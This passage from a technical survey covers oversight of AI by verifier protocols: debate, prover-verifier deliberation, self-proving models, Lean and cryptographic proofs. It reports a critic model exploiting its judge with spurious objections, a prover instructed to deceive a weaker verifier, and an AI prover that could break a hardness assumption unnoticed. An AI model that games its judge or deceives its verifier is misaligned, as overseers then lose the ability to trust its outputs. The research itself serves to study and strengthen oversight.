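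Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. Kenton and colleagues say that the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They think the task explains part of the difference. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems, and they had restricted its reasoning, apparently to leave room for improvement.

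Selecting answers can have the same effect as training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, had a model produce up to 20 solutions to each of ten programming questions and kept the one most likely to convince the judge. Producing more candidates raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, which is consistent with the earlier calculation about repeated attempts. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Optimizing the critic as well brought small gains that were not statistically significant. Ten questions are too few to establish the size of any of these effects.

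These experiments test how well a verifier resists an optimizing prover, but only up to the amount of training or selection the researchers used. They also depend on problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues note that without such answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so would not know when to stop training.

### Questioning a prover before accepting its answer

After training, a verifier can also be used to decide which answers to trust. *Trust but Verify* tests a protocol called prover-verifier deliberation, in which neither model is trained further.

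1. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five separate claims.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. If it reaches no verdict within 12 turns, the run counts as a rejection.

The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Other answers can go to a person or a stronger model. The main result is therefore the accuracy of the accepted answers, which can be high even if the verifier misses many errors.

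The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Zhang and colleagues later sorted the runs by whether the prover's initial answer was right. In their results, "accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy otherwise |
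|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 83 of 153 (54.2%) | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 109 of 190 (57.4%) | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) | 59.0% | 31.0% |

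Accuracy on accepted answers can be a poor measure of a verifier, as the Gemini pair on GPQA shows. The answers its verifier accepted were right 97.3% of the time, but the prover's first answers were already right 96% of the time. The verifier accepted three of the eight wrong answers and failed to accept 81 of the right ones.

On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that an answer was wrong. *Trust but Verify* suggests that a verifier without enough knowledge challenges the claims it partly understands and accepts the ones it cannot evaluate. As Zhang and colleagues point out, comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the others requires knowing which answers are correct, although the paper presents this reversal as a warning sign that can be used without known answers.

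The two papers also report different figures for the Sonnet–Haiku pair on GPQA. In *Trust but Verify*, the accepted answers cover 77% of the questions and are 84.2% accurate. In the later paper, which draws on the earlier project's records, they cover 55% and are 93.5% accurate. For a third pair on HLE, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the earlier paper reports that accepted answers were 4.3 points more accurate than the others. Zhang and colleagues state that the records omit changes of answer, so nobody can calculate this figure from them.

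A stronger verifier mainly made rejection a better sign that an answer was wrong. When GPT-5.5-pro replaced Flash-Lite as the verifier for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of GPQA questions with accepted answers rose from 57% to 75%. Accuracy on accepted answers stayed at 97.3%, while accuracy on the rest fell from 90.7% to 80.0%. The run with the stronger verifier also allowed up to six attempts per question and used about 29 model calls instead of four, so the verifier may not account for all of the difference.

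Using the same model in both roles worked less well. When Sonnet argued for an answer and verified it within one response, it always accepted the answer unless the instructions required it to raise at least one challenge. With that requirement, accepted answers were 13.6 points more accurate than the rest, compared with 29.1 points when Haiku verified under similar instructions.

A simpler method did about as well as deliberation. *Trust but Verify* also sampled eight answers per question from Sonnet and kept the answer only when all eight agreed. The answers it kept were 91.5% accurate and covered 72% of the GPQA questions. This method took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the basic version of deliberation. The two methods caught partly different errors. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and deliberation flagged eight of those.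 On the 107 questions where both methods indicated confidence, accuracy was 96.3%.

### Deliberately wrong defences

In these runs, the prover argued for the answer it judged correct. Zhang and colleagues removed this condition in two stress tests on GPQA, with Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. They gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. In the second test, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked it to keep its defence convincing. They did not tell Haiku about either instruction.

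Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%) in the first test and 18 of 198 (9.1%) in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the runs counted as rejections ended because of formatting errors, which hardly affects the rates.

Both rates are lower than the 14.9% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted on the same set of questions. The difference could be chance, since there were only 47 honest mistakes, or it could come from which questions were involved. Sonnet's honest mistakes were probably concentrated on hard questions, where Haiku may not have known the answer either, while the deliberate errors covered all 198 questions, including easy ones. A prover that could choose which false claims to defend would pick ones on hard questions, and its success rate could be well above 9%.

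The stress tests measure resistance to two sets of instructions. Sonnet received no training against Haiku and could not practise on a copy of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not use these rates as the bound on false passes that their soundness theorem requires.

### Judging research proposals

Researchers can score a judge on science questions and mathematics problems because these have known answers. Much of the work that people hope to oversee, including AI safety research, has no such answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

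Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% for revised judgments in which they reported strong confidence. The final test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals with confident judgments and scores at least two points apart out of five.

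Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the test's labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

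Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot rank the models reliably.

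TASTE measures average agreement with researchers on pairs chosen because the researchers' preferences were clear. Closer comparisons would probably be harder for both models and people. The proposals also came from a model that was not rewarded for persuading these judges. If developers used such a judge to train a model to write proposals, they would start with a signal little better than chance and have no answer key to check whether it was getting worse.

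## Neural provers with exact verifiers

For some tasks, a short program can check any answer that comes with a proof, so nobody needs to train a judge. The verifier is then exact, and the soundness theorems apply without modification. They cover every possible prover, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Training the network affects only completeness, which is how often it can prove correct answers.

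### Self-proving models

Suppose a student asks a language model an algebra question and it answers 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but the student can't tell from that average whether this answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to prove each answer to a verifier program $V$.

The verifier needs a soundness error of at most $s$, which is a worst-case bound, but the model only has to do well on average. If $\mu$ is a distribution of questions and $P_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, its verifiability is

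$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim P_\theta(x)}\left[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P_\theta\right].$$

A model with verifiability $\beta$ gives correct answers with probability at least $\beta - s$, because wrong answers contribute at most $s$ to $\beta$. Developers can measure verifiability on new questions without an answer key, because the formula doesn't include the right answers. If users ask questions unlike those in training, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most $s$.

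Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The model receives two whole numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and answers with their greatest common divisor $y$ and two more whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, as a proof. The verifier checks that $y$ divides both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and that

$$a x_1 + b x_2 = y.$$

For 84 and 30, the answer 6 could come with $a = -1$ and $b = 3$, since $-84 + 90 = 6$. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides $-84 + 90$, so no common divisor is larger than 6. An answer of 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 30, and an answer of 3 fails because every integer combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The verifier needs no randomness, and its soundness error is zero.

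### Training a network to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In the first, Transcript Learning, the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of conversations that the verifier accepted. If an efficient honest prover exists, developers can run it to produce these conversations. Otherwise, they can sometimes choose a proof first and build a question from it. For example, factoring $p - 1$ for a given prime $p$ is generally hard, but a developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Questions made this way may differ from the ones users ask, and the model may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

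In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model answers a question and then interacts with the verifier. If the verifier accepts, the developers adjust the weights to make the model's replies in that interaction more likely. This requires no example proofs, but the model must already convince the verifier some of the time, so Amit and colleagues first train it with Transcript Learning.

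The feedback method's updates provably follow the gradient of verifiability on average. Transcript Learning instead follows the gradient of a lower bound on verifiability, the probability that the model reproduces an accepted conversation exactly. Transcript Learning also provably converges, but only under a concavity assumption that deep networks generally violate. In that theorem, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the proof's length.

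The experiments used a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof on about 385 of 1,000 test pairs, and the verifier rejected all of those. Verifier feedback helped, but it took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for Transcript Learning. The model did best when its training examples included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds $a$ and $b$ by repeated division. It could then prove answers even for pairs that require more steps than the examples showed.

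An ordinary program computes greatest common divisors faster than any network. Because the proof is a single message, the experiment provides no evidence about whether networks can learn long interactive proofs such as the sum-check protocol. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own model.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their feedback method. The soundness guarantee does not automatically carry over, because it requires a verifier proven to reject every wrong answer, except with probability $s$. A program that runs a handful of tests on code is exact, but it can still accept faulty code, as Iyengar's comparison showed.

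### Proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean, which AI developers often use, are programs that check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of their logic. Amit and colleagues note that models trained to write Lean proofs can count as self-proving models. The verifier sends no queries and reads the entire proof, so the proof has to be short enough to write out. Czerner and colleagues' two-prover protocol for SAT solvers avoids that limit because its verifier never reads the whole refutation.

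In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow lists two results with Lean proofs: a faster method for multiplying matrices and the unique games conjecture. The conjecture is about two-prover games in which each answer from one prover fits exactly one answer from the other. The proof establishes that it is NP-hard to distinguish such games that the provers can almost always win from those they can almost never win. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, which is a limit on completeness. The low success rate is no reason to doubt the results with Lean proofs, because Lean applies the same checks however many attempts failed.

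Later that month, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of fixed length is satisfiable, and counts the solutions, in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\, 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

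Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than this one.

Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to check whether the statement means what they intended. For example, someone might formalize the claim that some algorithm solves 3-SAT in very few steps, but define a step so that it can include any amount of computation. An algorithm that does everything in one step would satisfy that statement. Lean would accept a correct proof of this worthless theorem, and a training process that rewards accepted proofs would reward it too.

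Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, made this check for OpenAI's result and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem, with the weaker bound. Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof, but no theorem bounds the chance that the reader misjudges it. The gap between the formal statement and the original claim is wider when the claim is in ordinary language. A formal proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification leaves out something the user needs.

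### Checking how accurate a model is

Exact verifiers can also check claims about machine learning. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced interactive proofs for this purpose in 2021. In their setting, a prover tries to show a verifier that a model's error rate is low, without the verifier having to label a large test set.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) summarizes the method. To measure the error to within $\eta$, the verifier has the prover label on the order of $1/\eta^2$ random examples. The verifier also obtains about $1/\eta$ correct labels, which it keeps hidden and uses to test the prover's answers. A prover that mislabels many examples is likely to get some of the hidden ones wrong. For an accuracy of one percentage point, this takes roughly 10,000 labels from the prover and 100 from the verifier, ignoring constant factors. Acceptance certifies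 only an average over the chosen distribution, so any single prediction may still be wrong.

Even 100 labels may be too many if each requires a laboratory experiment. Canetti and colleagues reduce the number to one by using two competing provers, one of which must be honest. In their example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. If a small additive error is acceptable, the protocol works as follows.

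1. The researcher draws random proteins and asks both provers for the two models' predictions and the true results.
2. If the provers disagree on any value, the researcher checks one disputed value, by running the experiment or the model.
3. The researcher then uses only the values from the prover who was right, and picks the model with fewer errors.

One check is enough because the honest prover never reports a false value, so a single false value exposes the liar.

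Random samples don't help if the two models rarely disagree. If they differ on one protein in a billion, a sample of a million has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. Canetti and colleagues have the provers help the researcher sample only the cases where the models disagree. The researcher picks a random position in the list of all such cases, then finds the case at that position using the provers' counts of how many cases lie in each part of the list. As in the prime-counting game, the honest prover can challenge a false count.

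With on the order of $1 + 1/\varepsilon^2$ of these samples, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times that of the better model. If the better model is wrong once in a million cases and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chosen one is wrong at most 1.1 times in a million. This bound applies when predictions are either right or wrong and every input is equally likely. For other error measures and distributions, the factor rises to $3 + \varepsilon$. With a single prover, the verifier would need the true result for almost every possible input to reach comparable accuracy.

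The protocol certifies only which of the two models is better, and both may be bad. If the provers can only query the models, the honest prover may need exponentially many queries, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid that.

### Checking a dataset before buying it

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) considers buyers who want to check a dataset without seeing much of it. It treats a dataset as a probability distribution over $k$ possible records. In one protocol, two sellers act as provers. Each knows only their own dataset, and they try to convince a buyer that the two datasets are very different, so that buying both is worthwhile. The number of sample records the buyer needs does not grow with $k$. Without the provers, the buyer would need on the order of $k^{2/3}$ samples, or roughly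 100 million for a trillion possible records.

A game like the one with two graphs shows how a few samples can be enough. Suppose a single seller claims that a dataset is far from uniform noise. The buyer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to show the seller a record from the dataset or one chosen uniformly at random, then asks which it is. If the dataset is uniform noise, the seller can only guess, but if it is very different, a seller who knows the dataset will usually be right.

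The opposite claim is much harder to verify. To confirm that a dataset is uniform over $k$ possible records, the buyer needs on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ samples, which is about a million when $k$ is a trillion. Extra provers who all know the same dataset don't reduce this number. The buyer already knows what uniform noise looks like, so it could simulate the honest provers itself. A protocol that needed fewer samples would therefore give a test that works without provers and uses fewer samples than theorists have proved necessary.

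The two-seller protocol certifies only that the datasets differ. Two useless datasets can be very different, so the buyer still has to decide whether either is worth having. The guarantee also holds only if the samples come from the datasets on sale and the sellers do not communicate during the questioning.

### Checking a training run

A company that rents computers to train a model may want to know that the provider ran the right program on the right data. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes replication, in which several servers do the same computation. One version, by Canetti and others, gives the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one.

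The idea resembles the halving game. The servers send short fingerprints of their state at different points in the computation, and the client searches for the first step where the fingerprints differ. For a training run of $2^{20}$ updates, about a million, 20 comparisons are enough to find the disputed update. The client can then redo that update itself, or continue the search within it down to a single operation.

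The method works only if honest servers always get identical results. Floating-point arithmetic rounds each result, so the order of additions can change the sum. In the standard 64-bit format, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Two honest servers that add the same numbers in different orders could get different weights, so the training program has to fix the order of every operation, which may slow it down.

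Woodcock and colleagues warn that replication usually assumes that servers fail independently, although cloud servers often share hardware and software. If every server uses the same faulty library, all may report the same wrong result, and the client will have no dispute to investigate. Even when the method works, it certifies only that the training run followed its instructions, so the resulting model could still be inaccurate or unsafe because of its training data.

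### Proofs of inference

Inference is the computation that turns a user's input into a model's output. Someone who pays a company to run a large model may want proof that the company didn't substitute a smaller one. The company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, then attach to each output a short proof that those weights produced it from the user's input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

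As with the digit classifier's votes, such a proof shows that the computation was carried out correctly, but not that the answer is right. It also doesn't show that the published weights are those of the advertised model, unless someone has checked the fingerprint against that model.

The prover's work has long been the main obstacle. In 2022, Woodcock and colleagues found that some verifiers were efficient enough for real problems, but the prover's overhead appeared to limit these systems to smaller computations. Flock's speed on hash computations shows that provers have become fast for some tasks, but it doesn't show how much overhead they would add for language models. A network with ten billion weights does roughly ten billion multiplications for each word or part of a word it generates, so even a small overhead per multiplication makes the total overhead large.

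A verifier that has the weights can check much of a neural network's computation without cryptography, because most of it is matrix multiplication. The prover processes a batch of inputs and sends the result of each multiplication. The verifier checks these results with Freivalds' test and computes the simpler steps between them itself. The test compares results exactly, so the network has to use whole-number arithmetic or some other method that avoids rounding differences.

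### Soundness that depends on a hard problem

Some of these checks are proofs, while others are arguments and depend on a hardness assumption.

| What the verifier checks | Sound against unlimited computing power? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | Yes | None |
| Lean proof | Yes | The formal statement says what people mean |
| Accuracy of a model | Yes | The prover cannot tell which labels the verifier knows |
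| Better of two models | Yes | One prover is honest |
| Difference between two datasets | Yes | Genuine samples and separated sellers |
| Training run on several servers | No, because it uses fingerprints | One server is honest and results are reproducible |
| Inference, with a short cryptographic proof | No | The fingerprint belongs to the right model |

Guan and colleagues point out that the proof systems used in practice today rely on unproven assumptions. Some assume only that nobody can find two files with the same hash, while others make stronger assumptions to run faster.

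One common way to commit to a secret number $v$ shows what can go wrong. The prover publishes

$$C = vG + rH,$$

where $r$ is a random number and $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. The prover is bound to $v$ only if it doesn't know the number $k$ for which $H = kG$. Suppose it discovers that $k = 3$. Then $5G + 2H$ and $8G + H$ both equal $11G$, so the prover can commit once and later claim that the secret number was either 5 or 8. Finding $k$ is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the commitment is only as safe as that problem is hard.

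Guan and colleagues report that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leads to a subexponential algorithm for this problem. The refutation has held up, and several researchers have since posted simpler versions. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another from late November.

This doesn't mean that anyone can break such commitments in practice. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm does no better than trying every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem concerns how running time grows as inputs get larger, whereas a proof system uses problems of one fixed size. An attack based on this algorithm would probably be impractical too, but a later improvement might make one practical.

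The refutation also weakens some results about what verifiers cannot do. Canetti and colleagues argue that the provers in their most accurate protocol need exponential time even if they can read the models' code, because otherwise the protocol could solve problems such as 3-SAT too quickly. That argument no longer supports an exponential lower bound based on 3-SAT, but it still suggests that the protocol cannot run in polynomial time, as long as 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. Their separate bound for provers that can only query the models needs no such assumption.

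A hardness assumption is riskier when the prover is an AI system that is good at mathematics. Cryptographers normally learn from public research that a problem is becoming easier to solve. The Claude model found its 3-SAT algorithm without human input, so a similar model acting as a prover might find an attack before anyone else knows it exists. Guan and colleagues cite the growing scrutiny of these assumptions as a reason to use resets instead of cryptography.
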